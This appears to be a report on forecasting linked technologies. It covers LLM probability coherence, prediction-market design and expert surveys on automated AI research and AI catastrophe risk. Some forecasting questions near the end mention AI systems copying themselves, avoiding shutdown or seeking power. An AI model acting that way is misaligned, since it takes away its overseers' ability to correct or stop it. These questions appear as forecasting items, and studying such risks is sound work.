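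*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures the incoherence of a model's probabilities by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading on them. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists only if the probabilities on offer are incoherent. In one example, a model gave a share a 40.00% chance of a small fall the next day and a 38.33% chance of a small rise, but an 81.67% chance of one or the other. Someone who bought $1 contracts on the first two and sold one on the third would pay 78.33 cents and receive 81.67 cents, and the contracts' payouts would cancel in every outcome. The guaranteed profit is 3.34 cents, or about 1.1 cents per contract.

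Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the chances of such events on 100 combinations of share and day. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still inaccurate, for example by being certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%.

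Most of the further experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, and several are relevant to linked technologies. Adding questions about pairs of shares, such as whether both would rise, increased the guaranteed profit by 0.24 cents per dollar, which is more than the entire profit in the basic test. Questions about shares two, five and ten years ahead produced between 0.7 and 0.8 cents per dollar. Forecasts also became much less coherent when the person asking added an irrelevant remark, such as a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

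The simplest remedy, having the model answer all 14 questions about a share together, worked best and almost eliminated the incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar tried this with only one model and one subject, but it is easy to copy. An organiser could put the race question, the conditional pair and the plain question about fusion in a single request.

### Why coherence alone adds little accuracy

When two forecasts contradict each other, the numbers alone are not enough to tell which one is wrong. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a fusion plant will be running by 2035 and a 40% chance by 2040. These can't both be right, because a plant that runs by 2035 also counts as running by 2040. The smallest correction sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 40% by 2035 and 50% by 2040, the correction improves both forecasts. If they are 30% and 40%, it improves the 2035 forecast but worsens the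 2040 one, which was exactly right. The numbers come from an election example in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026).

Yuan and colleagues, at the investment firm Bridgewater and MIT, looked for a better way to correct forecasts by using the reasons behind them. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its opposite, a full set of alternatives, or stricter and looser versions of the same event. GPT-5.1, with access to a search engine, answered each question separately and explained its answer. The researchers then trained a smaller model to read the whole group, including the explanations, and revise the probabilities. The training rewarded accuracy and coherence and discouraged large changes.

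The method improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, on 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026. It also reduced three measures of incoherence by 82% to 90%. The table compares the method with the alternatives, and the last column covers answers that should add up to 100%.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
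| Trained without a reward for coherence | −9.7% | −52% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest correction that makes answers coherent | −2.8% | −100% |
| Full method without the explanations | −2.7% | −82% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the answers coherent | +4.0% | −100% |

Forcing the answers to agree improved accuracy by only 2.8%. Removing the explanations from the full method cut its gain to about the same level, although the answers stayed nearly as coherent. Removing the reward for coherence did not reduce the gain. The accuracy gain therefore seems to come from rereading the evidence, with coherence as a useful but separate benefit.

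In another variant, the smaller model read ten explanations for the same question rather than explanations for different questions. Its gain of 8.9% was not significantly different from the full method's. Plain averaging gained 6.6%, which was also not significantly different, so an organiser who cares only about accuracy could get much of the benefit by running a forecaster ten times and averaging the results.

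The method covers two of the relations that matter in a technology race. The probabilities of "AI first", "fusion first" and "neither" must add up to 100%, and a later deadline can never lower the probability that a technology arrives by then. The method does not cover conditional questions, so it would not catch the forecaster who gives 52%, 28% and 55%.

Training on real outcomes may also make answers more coherent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 52,000 questions they generated from news articles, and its long-term predictions became much more consistent.

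Probabilities for three outcomes may not add up to 100% when a system is asked about each outcome separately, even if exactly one must occur. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial system that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. They gave it texts to classify under three labels, exactly one of which applied, and asked about each label separately. The three probabilities added up to 114% on average. These were not forecasts, but splitting a question about which technology arrives first into three separate questions could produce the same error.

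### Human judgement of causes and effects

People make a similar mistake. According to support theory, a psychological theory that Li and colleagues summarise, people's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to about 100%, but their probabilities for three or more alternatives add up to more. Spelling out the ways an event could happen also makes it seem more likely. A question that lists ways AI could speed up fusion may therefore get a higher probability than one that does not.

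The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman concluded in *Causal Schemas in Judgments under Uncertainty* (1980) that people reason more confidently from causes to effects than from effects to causes. They asked 165 people whether it was more probable that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. The two probabilities are equal if blue eyes are equally common in both generations, and 75 people said they were equal. Of the rest, 69 thought the first was more probable and 21 the second.

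A forecaster can check an estimate of P(B | A) by also estimating the backward question, P(A | B), because P(A) × P(B | A) and P(B) × P(A | B) both equal the chance that both events happen. If the AI has a 50% chance of arriving, fusion has a 40% chance, and fusion has a 52% chance given the AI, then the chance that the AI has arrived, given that fusion has, must be 0.5 × 0.52 / 0.4 = 65%. Someone who can easily imagine AI leading to fusion, but sees little reason to infer AI from a working fusion plant, will probably give a lower number and can then reconsider both conditional estimates.

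Tversky and Kahneman also asked people whether fuel rationing in the 1990s would be more likely if solar heating had spread widely in the 1980s or if it had not. Most people thought rationing was more likely without solar heating, presumably because solar heating saves fuel. But households turn to solar heating when they expect fuel to be scarce, so its spread would also have been a sign of coming shortages, and Tversky and Kahneman thought this mattered more than the fuel saved. People were asked what they would expect if they saw solar heating spread, but they answered as if someone had caused it to spread. Forecasters answering a pair of conditional questions about AI and fusion could do the same, and their answers would then be closer to estimates of one technology's effect on the other than to the conditional probabilities the organisers score.

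Later experiments challenged the idea that people reason better from cause to effect. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2011), in *Asymmetries in Predictive and Diagnostic Reasoning*, asked people to judge the probability of an effect given its cause and of a cause given its effect. They also asked how common each cause was, how strongly it produced the effect, and how strong the other causes were, and used these answers to calculate what the probabilities should have been. People's judgements from effect to cause closely matched the calculations, but their judgements from cause to effect did not, because they neglected the other causes.

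Suppose AI would have a 30% chance of producing fusion, and ordinary engineering independently has a 28% chance. The chance of fusion given AI is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.72, or about 50%. A forecaster who thinks only about what AI could do will answer 30%.

In *When Good Evidence Goes Bad* (2011), the same three researchers found that learning of a weak cause in favour of an outcome can make people judge it less likely than if they had learned nothing, because they neglect other causes. This happened even though other people agreed that the cause was favourable. Forecasters could therefore give fusion a lower probability when a question mentions a modest AI milestone than when it doesn't. Organisers can guard against this by first asking for the chance of fusion without AI.

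Some gaps between the two directions are not errors. Meder, Mayrhofer and Waldmann (2014), in *Structure Induction in Diagnostic Causal Reasoning*, argued that people who infer a cause from an effect should also consider whether the two are connected at all, since a pattern in a small sample may be chance. Participants' answers depended on how reliable the connection looked. There is no sample for AI and fusion, so a forecaster who discounts the connection may be allowing for real doubt about whether it exists.

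## The record of prediction markets on linked technologies

Between 2011 and 2015, George Mason University ran two public prediction markets in which forecasters could link one question to another. DAGGRE covered world events and SciCast covered science and technology. IARPA, which later proposed the tests with Civilization games, funded both.

Linking two questions lets news about one change the forecast on the other. George Mason University (2014) gave the example of honeybee losses affecting forecasts of cherry production. Charles Twardy, who led SciCast, told Science 2.0 that forecasters could make the chances of a new kind of solar cell depend on the price of a key material. A forecaster could have linked AI that can do research to fusion power in the same way.

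### The logarithmic market scoring rule

In an ordinary market, people can buy only if somebody else wants to sell. Few people trade on obscure scientific questions, so a buyer may find no seller. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, addressed this problem with market scoring rules, under which a program acts as the market maker and takes the other side of every trade at a price set by a formula.

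SciCast users changed the current probability directly, and the program adjusted their points once the answer was known:

change in points = b × ln(x / p)

Here p is the outcome's probability before the user's change, and x is its probability afterwards. The organisers choose b, which sets the size of the stakes.

Suppose b is 100 and a forecaster raises the chance of fusion by 2040 from 50% to 80%. If fusion arrives in time, the forecaster gains 100 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) = 47 points. If not, the forecaster loses 92 points, because the chance of no fusion fell from 50% to 20%. Someone who believes the chance is 80% expects to gain 19 points, more than from any other change.

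A second forecaster then lowers the probability to 60%, and will lose 29 points if fusion arrives and gain 69 if it doesn't. If fusion arrives, the program awards a net 47 − 29 = 18 points. This equals 100 × ln(0.6 / 0.5), so the total depends only on the first and last probabilities. Since the question started at 50%, the program can never award more than a net 100 × ln 2 = 69 points on it, however many people trade.

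Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2016), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, compared a logarithmic market with an ordinary one in a randomised test with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. The logarithmic market was more accurate, most clearly when there were few traders.

### Linking AI to fusion

The George Mason markets usually started with all questions independent, and they stayed that way until a user's trade created a correlation, according to Overcoming Bias. Suppose AI stands at 50% and fusion at 40%, with no link between them. A forecaster who thinks that fusion has a 52% chance if the AI arrives and a 28% chance if it does not can make two conditional trades. With b at 100, the points are:

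| Outcome | Fusion given AI, 40% to 52% | Fusion given no AI, 40% to 28% |
|---|---|---|
| AI and fusion | +26 | 0 |
| AI, no fusion | −22 | 0 |
| Fusion, no AI | 0 | −36 |
| Neither | 0 | +18 |

The program cancels the first trade if the AI does not arrive and the second if it does. Fusion's overall chance is still 40% after both trades, but the two probabilities now move together. If news raises the chance of AI to 80%, fusion's chance rises to 47% without anybody trading on fusion. If a fusion plant starts working, the chance of AI rises from 50% to 65%. The link works in both directions because it records a correlation, whatever its cause.

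Thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible combinations of answers, too many for a program to store a probability for each. *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Laskey, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes how DAGGRE and SciCast used a Bayesian network instead, which is a diagram with arrows between questions. For each question, the program stores only the probabilities of its answers given the answers to the questions that point to it.

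One network linked 18 SciCast questions from 2014 about ice, wildlife and pollution. In it, for example, the volume of Arctic sea ice depended directly on the ice's thickness and extent. Listing a probability for every combination of answers would have required more than 200 billion probabilities, while the network needed about 1,500.

The arrows also let forecasters express a common cause. A forecaster who thinks AI and fusion are connected only by computing power could link each to a question about computing power, but not to each other. News about AI would still move fusion's price, because it would be evidence about computing power, but only until the computing power question resolved.

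### Size, accuracy and closure

SciCast reached more people than DAGGRE, but its participants had more questions to cover. Its figures below come from the slides *SciCast*, by Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015).

| | DAGGRE | SciCast |
|---|---|---|
| Open | October 2011 to May 2013 | November 2013 to June 2015 |
| Questions | About 100 at a time | About 800 |
| Participants | More than 3,000 | More than 10,000 |
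| Forecasts per day | About 80 | About 200 |

SciCast averaged about one new forecast per question every four days, while DAGGRE averaged almost one per question each day.

Hanson, Twardy and colleagues report in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that DAGGRE paid its users a total of $3,000 a month, with no reward for accuracy. SciCast could not pay anyone when it launched, but Overcoming Bias' *SciCast Pays Out Big!* describes a later four-week test in which active users could win badges on Wednesdays, $25 gift cards on Fridays and both on Tuesdays. The gift cards caused large bursts of activity, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. SciCast then offered about $64,000 in prizes to the 150 best forecasters over four months.

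The main evidence for SciCast's accuracy is an IARPA poster, *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*, which reports that independent tests found SciCast up to 40% more accurate than existing benchmarks. Because 40% was the best result, the average improvement was probably smaller. The figure also does not separate the benefit of linking questions from the benefit of having thousands of forecasters, so it is weak evidence that linking improves accuracy.

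It is also unclear how often people used the links. Laskey and colleagues do not count the linked trades, but they mention that the program very rarely had trouble working out which losses a user could cover. Many overlapping linked trades would have caused such trouble, so most users probably made few. SciCast's programmers had written a faster method for these cases but never needed to install it.

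Some users did not even understand the basic trades. One successful trader recalled earning a huge number of points from people who misunderstood SciCast's simplified mode.

SciCast closed in June 2015, when IARPA's two-year programme ended. Its organisers hoped to reopen it that autumn with a new sponsor, but it was still closed in January 2016. One of its launch questions was whether Amazon would deliver packages by drone by the end of 2017. Forecasters put the chance at slightly more than 50%, but the market closed two and a half years before the deadline. DAGGRE's questions usually resolved within a year, so neither project shows how well linked markets forecast technologies that may be decades away.

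### Three races on Manifold

Manifold has no automatic links between its questions about AI and fusion. Separate groups of traders set each price, so the prices can contradict each other. In April 2025, the page for *Will we get AGI before we get fusion reactors?* showed these prices for three races:

| Race | Price |
|---|---|
| AGI before fusion | 56% |
| AGI before a human walks on Mars | 69% |
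| Fusion before a human walks on Mars | 50% |

AI has advanced a great deal since then, so these prices are more useful as a test of coherence than as current forecasts.

The statements "AGI arrives before fusion", "fusion arrives before Mars" and "Mars arrives before AGI" cannot all be true, because the three events would then follow each other in a circle. They cannot all be false either, because that would make a circle in the other direction. Leaving out ties, one or two of them must be true, so their probabilities must add up to between 100% and 200%. The market prices were 56%, 50% and 31%, which add up to 137%, so they are coherent.

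This test is easy to pass because, with the other two prices fixed, the chance of AGI arriving before the Mars milestone could have been anything from 6% to 100%.

The constant-rate model gives a tougher test. If AGI has a 56% chance of arriving before fusion, its arrival rate is 56 / 44 = 1.27 times fusion's. If it has a 69% chance of arriving before a Mars landing, its rate is 69 / 31 = 2.23 times that of the landing. Fusion's rate should then be 2.23 / 1.27 = 1.75 times that of a Mars landing, which gives fusion a 64% chance of arriving first, compared with the market price of 50%.

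A causal link could explain the difference if AGI would speed up a Mars landing more than it would speed up fusion. In the constant-rate model, the effect on the landing would have to be 3.5 times as large. That is possible, but AGI would help rocket engineers and fusion engineers in many of the same ways. A simpler explanation is that the markets had few traders, with only 76 on the AGI and fusion question.

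Manifold also had a question about fusion for each year. The market probability of a working fusion reactor was 71% before 2040 and 70% before 2041. This is incoherent, since a later deadline should never have a lower probability.

A trader could have bought Yes for 2041 at 70 cents and No for 2040 at 29 cents, or 99 cents in total. At least one of the two contracts is certain to pay $1, and both pay if fusion arrives during 2040. But the guaranteed profit is only 1 cent, and the trader might have to wait almost 15 years for it, a return of about 0.07% a year. Any sizable purchase would also have moved the prices and removed the profit.

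Prices for several races can also show roughly when traders expect a technology. The same page gave AGI a 33% chance of arriving before the next person walks on the Moon and a 69% chance of arriving before anyone walks on Mars. Assuming people return to the Moon before they reach Mars, these prices imply a 36% chance that AGI arrives between the two landings.

### What a joint price reveals

A market on whether two technologies will both arrive can reveal how strongly traders think they are linked. In the earlier example, AI costs 50 cents, fusion costs 40 cents and a contract on both costs 26 cents. If the two were unrelated, the contract on both would cost 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 cents. Statisticians measure the link with a correlation, which is 0 for unrelated events and 1 for events that always happen together:

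correlation = (P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)) / √(P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B)))

The prices give 0.06 / 0.245 = 0.24, a fairly weak link.

A real example is Manifold's *Will AGI, net positive nuclear fusion, and practical quantum computers be realized*, which requires all three by the end of 2039 and was priced at 30% in October 2025. Bolton Bailey, who ran the coin markets, wondered in the comments whether this price implied a correlation, given the prices for the separate technologies. Another user expected one, because AGI should greatly speed up the other two and fusion would make energy cheaper for AGI and quantum computing.

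Whether a 30% price for all three technologies arriving suggests a link between them depends on their separate prices. Suppose fusion was still at 71%, as it had been in April. If AGI was at 70% and quantum computers were at 60%, the chance of all three would be 0.71 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 30% with no link. If AGI was at 60% and quantum computers were at 50%, the chance without a link would be only 21%, so a price of 30% would suggest a positive one. Small errors in the separate prices can therefore make unrelated technologies look linked or hide a real link.

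The questions also have to define fusion the same way. The joint question requires a fusion facility to produce more energy than goes into it but, unlike Manifold's yearly questions, does not require the reactor to run for 24 hours. Fusion should therefore be more likely under the joint question, and using a price from the yearly questions would make the correlation look too strong.

### Why absurd events cost 50 cents

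Polymarket, a website where people bet real money, ran a group of markets on what would happen before the release of the video game Grand Theft Auto VI. One asked whether Jesus Christ would return first. Contracts on even the most absurd events cost almost 50 cents, because of the neither rule. Under Polymarket's rules, each contract paid 50 cents if neither the event nor the game had arrived by the deadline. The fair price, ignoring interest, was

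price = P(event first) + 0.5 × P(neither by the deadline).

The first term is practically zero for an absurd event, so a price of 48 cents means a 96% chance that the game misses the deadline. Traders were in effect betting on the game's release date.

Suppose the game is almost certain to miss the deadline, and the contract for a more plausible event costs 55 cents while the absurd ones cost 48. The contract pays only 50 cents more if the event happens than if it doesn't, so the 7-cent difference implies about a 14% chance that the event comes first, rather than 55%.

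The same rule would change the price of AI beating fusion. The table uses the constant-rate model, in which AI has a 2/3 chance of eventually coming first, and compares three rules for settling the market if neither arrives.

| Deadline | Chance of neither | Resolves No | Pays 50 cents | Refunds the purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 86% | 9 cents | 52 cents | 67 cents |
| Ten years | 22% | 52 cents | 63 cents | 67 cents |
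| Thirty years | 1% | 66 cents | 66 cents | 67 cents |

With a one-year deadline, the same beliefs give a price of 9, 52 or 67 cents, depending on the market's rule for what happens if neither technology arrives. Readers could easily mistake the 52-cent price for a sign of a close race, even though AI is twice as likely as fusion to arrive first. With a thirty-year deadline the rule hardly matters, because at least one of the technologies will almost certainly have arrived by then.

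Organisers who want a price that people can read directly could sell a separate contract for each of the three outcomes.

### Ties and technicalities

Other details of the wording can decide a bet. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes traders who predicted an event correctly but lost money on technicalities in the resolution criteria.

Manifold's market on whether AGI or fusion comes first leaves open which date counts as the arrival of AGI. If a company announced AGI while a reactor was 20 hours into the required 24-hour run, AGI would win. But the company might have built the system in secret months earlier, or experts might take years to agree that it was AGI. The order would then depend on whether the market used the date the company built the system, the date it announced it or the date experts agreed.

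The wording requires the reactor to have been built by human civilization "or one of its descendants", so a reactor that AI systems built without human help would probably count.

The page does not cover a tie, though under a strict reading of "before" the market would resolve No. Ties are more likely in markets on mathematical problems. Paying each side 50 cents for a tie would be fair, but the price would then include half the chance of a tie. A separate contract for ties would avoid this.

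Without a neither rule, it is also unclear what happens if neither technology has arrived by 2100, which Manifold lists as the closing date.

### Money that traders cannot use for years

People who bet on a distant technology give up the interest they could have earned on their money. Suppose AI has a 10% arrival rate, fusion has a 5% rate and a trader can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A contract that pays $1 when AI arrives first is worth

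0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.04) = 53 cents

today, even though its chance of paying is 67%. A contract on fusion arriving first is worth 0.05 / 0.19 = 26 cents. One of the two is certain to pay $1 eventually, but together they are worth only 79 cents.

This trader will buy the AI contract only below 53 cents and bet against it only above 74 cents. If the trader plans to hold the contract until the race ends, they have no reason to correct a price between 53 and 74 cents. Someone who expects other traders to change their minds soon might still trade. A platform could remove the gap by paying 4% interest on the money it holds. Manifold's play money earns no interest at a bank, but users who spend it on a distant race cannot use it for questions that resolve next month.

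Conditional bets can lock up even more money. Suppose a trader makes nine 40-cent bets on fusion, each conditional on AI arriving in a different year from 2027 to 2035. AI can arrive in at most one of those years, and the market refunds the bets for the others, so the trader can lose no more than 40 cents. An ordinary platform would still hold $3.60. DAGGRE and SciCast were designed to account for such overlaps and let users spend the remaining points on other questions.

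## Expert panels on what automated AI research would lead to

Survey organisers can pay forecasters for their time instead of locking up their money, so they can ask about distant or unlikely conditions that few traders would bet on. Several groups have surveyed people on what would follow if AI systems could do AI research themselves. In these surveys, the possible cause, A, is automated AI research, and B is either much faster AI progress or its effects on society.

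### Defining a threefold speed-up

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight experts with experience forecasting AI and ten superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in tournaments or on forecasting platforms. Five of the experts had a relevant higher degree or research experience in machine learning.

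The organisers asked whether AI progress would become three times as fast. They measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. Its growth between two models is how many times the older model's computing power a team would have needed to match the newer model using the older algorithms, with about three months to adapt them. If the newer model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same result, effective compute grew fourfold.

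Forecasters estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. Because growth compounds, this would require at least the cube of the earlier average annual growth factor. As a hypothetical example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold in six years, and matching that in two years would take thousandfold growth each year.

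Judging whether two models built with different algorithms perform equally well is hard, especially if one is far more capable. Researchers have often compared how well models predict text, but this comparison misses the gains from later training, such as training a model to reason. The pilot relied instead on a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' economic value. The forecasters therefore had to predict the panel's judgement as well as the technology, as with Metaculus' Resolution Council.

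### Forecasts with and without conditions

The median forecasts of a threefold speed-up were:

| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

Both groups thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much. They expected faster gains from post-training, the further training a model gets after its main training run.

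The experts' forecast barely moved, which could mean that AI's success at month-long projects would hardly affect the chance of a speed-up, or that it would matter a lot but the experts already expected it. An expert with exactly the median views who gave AI a 50% chance of success would have to put the chance of a speed-up without that success at 19.5%, which fits the first explanation. If the expert were instead 95% sure of success, the chance without it would be about 10%, which fits the second.

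The superforecasters' median forecasts imply a tighter limit on the chance of AI success. A speed-up that comes with AI success cannot be more likely than a speed-up of any kind, so a forecaster who held both median views could give AI success at most a 0.08 / 0.18 = 44% chance. This limit is rough because the two medians may come from different people.

METR concluded that observing whether AI can compete with people on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. But the forecasts support this only if AI succeeds. If AI failed, a superforecaster who had given success a 30% chance would lower their forecast to about 4%, while an expert who had given it a 50% chance would stay near 20%, leaving a wider gap than before.

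Two other conditions had very different effects on the forecasts. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought a speed-up more likely than not, while some superforecasters were much more doubtful. Neither group's forecasts changed much if AI scored 1.4 on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning tasks that take people about a day. Many forecasters already expected AI to reach that score by 2027.

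The organisers also asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. For every event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar factors when assuming a threefold or even a tenfold speed-up, so the gap remained.

The forecasters' written explanations suggest why the two groups' forecasts differed. The experts generally assumed that a threefold speed-up meant AGI had arrived, and that AGI would transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided on whether it meant AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes. The medians could also easily have been different, since there were only 18 participants and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude.

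### Which conditions have since come true

The RE-Bench condition has probably come true. On this scale, 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is the level that human experts reached. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, on five of the seven tasks. A later model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.97 out of 1 when each attempt counted only as a pass or a fail, according to AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*. A pass does not show how far a model exceeded the human level, so we cannot tell from this score whether the average rose above 1.4. However, AI developers have released much stronger models since. The forecasters found this condition the least informative.

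The month-long research condition, which moved the superforecasters far more, is harder to settle. In November 2026, METR was still developing ways to measure how much AI helps researchers. According to *研究笔记*, a Chinese edition of METR's research notes, METR randomly gave participants one of two Claude models and eight hours to make a training script run faster. This compares how much two models help with one short task, so it doesn't test whether AI can outdo people over a month of open-ended research.

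### How experts built conditional trees

METR and its partners chose the conditions in the pilot, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute had earlier let experts suggest their own. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), it interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. The final question was whether AI would cause human extinction, defined as a world population below 5,000, by 2100.

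Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee first gave a probability for the final question, then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and would greatly raise that probability. The interviewee chose the best event, made it more concrete and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. They then assumed that it had happened and repeated these steps for a later date, such as 2050, and then for a third. The events formed one branch of a conditional tree.

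The interviewers originally fixed the dates at 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these did not suit people who expected AI to advance quickly, so interviewees began choosing their own. Many suggested dramatic, improbable events rather than less dramatic, more likely ones. The interviewers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

A team of question writers turned the suggestions into 75 resolvable questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. McCaslin and colleagues then chose 13 for closer study, and the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of those.

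The interviewers did not ask whether the links in a tree were causal. An event could raise someone's forecast of extinction because it would make extinction more likely or because it would reveal that AI was already dangerous. A reader on a forum asked why the experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if an alarming AI incident occurred than if none did, since such an incident might frighten governments into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. In another of its studies, people worried about AI had lowered their forecasts of catastrophe when they assumed that AI incidents would kill many people, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

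### Measuring the value of a question

To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated their value of information, which is how much a forecaster would expect to learn about the final question from the answer to an earlier one. If U is the final event and c is the earlier one, the formula is

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U)),

where D(p, q) = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

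D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared in Guan's proof. The result is how much the forecaster expects the answer to improve their log score on the final question.

Learning the answer to U itself gives the maximum VOI, −P(U) ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) ln(1 − P(U)). McCaslin and colleagues divide VOI by this maximum because people who are already nearly certain about U would otherwise always get tiny values.

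The earlier forecaster gives the AI a 50% chance, and gives fusion a 52% chance if the AI arrives and 28% if it doesn't, so fusion's overall chance is 40%. D(0.52, 0.40) is 0.029 and D(0.28, 0.40) is 0.031, which average to 0.030 out of a maximum of 0.673. Learning whether the AI arrives would therefore remove only about 4.5% of this forecaster's uncertainty about fusion, even though the two conditional forecasts are 24 points apart.

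A very unlikely event can be worth more. One superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance, and gave a 0.5% chance to AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or the internet. The forecaster thought the chance of extinction would rise to 10% if that happened. The event therefore accounted for half of the forecaster's total extinction risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), and it was worth 25% of the maximum.

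### Which questions came out on top

The table gives the average value of seven questions as a percentage of the maximum. Seven or eight superforecasters and four to six experts answered each question, except that no experts answered the first.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | 6.3% | – |
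| AI shuts many people out of bank accounts, elections or the internet | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Spending on AI is high but safety gets too little political attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both very capable and demonstrably aligned with human aims | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| AI does the work of top executives, or research productivity exceeds its 1930 level | 2050 | 0.3% | 1.1% |
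| AI matches human intelligence (from a forecasting platform) | 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |

The superforecasters learned most from events in which AI had already done harm, while the experts cared more about whether developers had aligned AI with human aims. Both groups gave a low score to the question that mentions research productivity, but that question also covers executives' work, so we can infer little from the score about research alone.

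The superforecasters rated the interview questions with answers due by 2030 as nine times more informative, on average, than popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. The ranking within the list is much less certain, and no difference between individual questions was statistically significant. The superforecaster with the one-in-200 event accounted for most of the second question's score, and the other seven averaged only about 0.5%.

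McCaslin and colleagues also asked seven superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four leading events. On average, they would put the risk at 10.7 times its current level if all four happened and 0.3 times if none did. By then, two of the seven had already raised their unconditional forecasts about fourfold over seven months or more, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. These changes were larger than the updates most single questions produced.

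A question's value of information depends entirely on the forecaster's own beliefs, so a question can score highly because the forecaster is wrong about how two events are linked. Testing those beliefs will take a long time. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) series, which includes four of the best questions, each also paired with the question about extinction, is not due to end until 2100.

### An attempt to settle a disagreement

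In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe. The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had 11 experts, all recommended by the project's funder and people in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks both groups read, argued and looked for questions that would narrow their disagreement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

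The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute these changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

One of the best questions they found for 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would show that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself or avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, the answer was expected to close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or roughly 5%. The institute's explanation is that if a single question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

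The two groups agreed much more about when AI would become powerful than about how long it would then take to replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would do better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans in that role, the skeptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045.

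The skeptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly and that people would still need to do some tasks even if AI could do most of them. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would lead to some very bad outcome, not necessarily extinction, over the next thousand years.

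### Whether forecasters change their minds as they say they will

These conditional forecasts are all predictions about what people will believe later. A study of biology novices let researchers compare such predictions with what forecasters did when a real result arrived.

The nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. They had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks that are steps in rebuilding a virus. The trial paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), notes that the best AI models already did better than experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters what share of each group would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

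| Median forecast or result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no significant difference. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, although the differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

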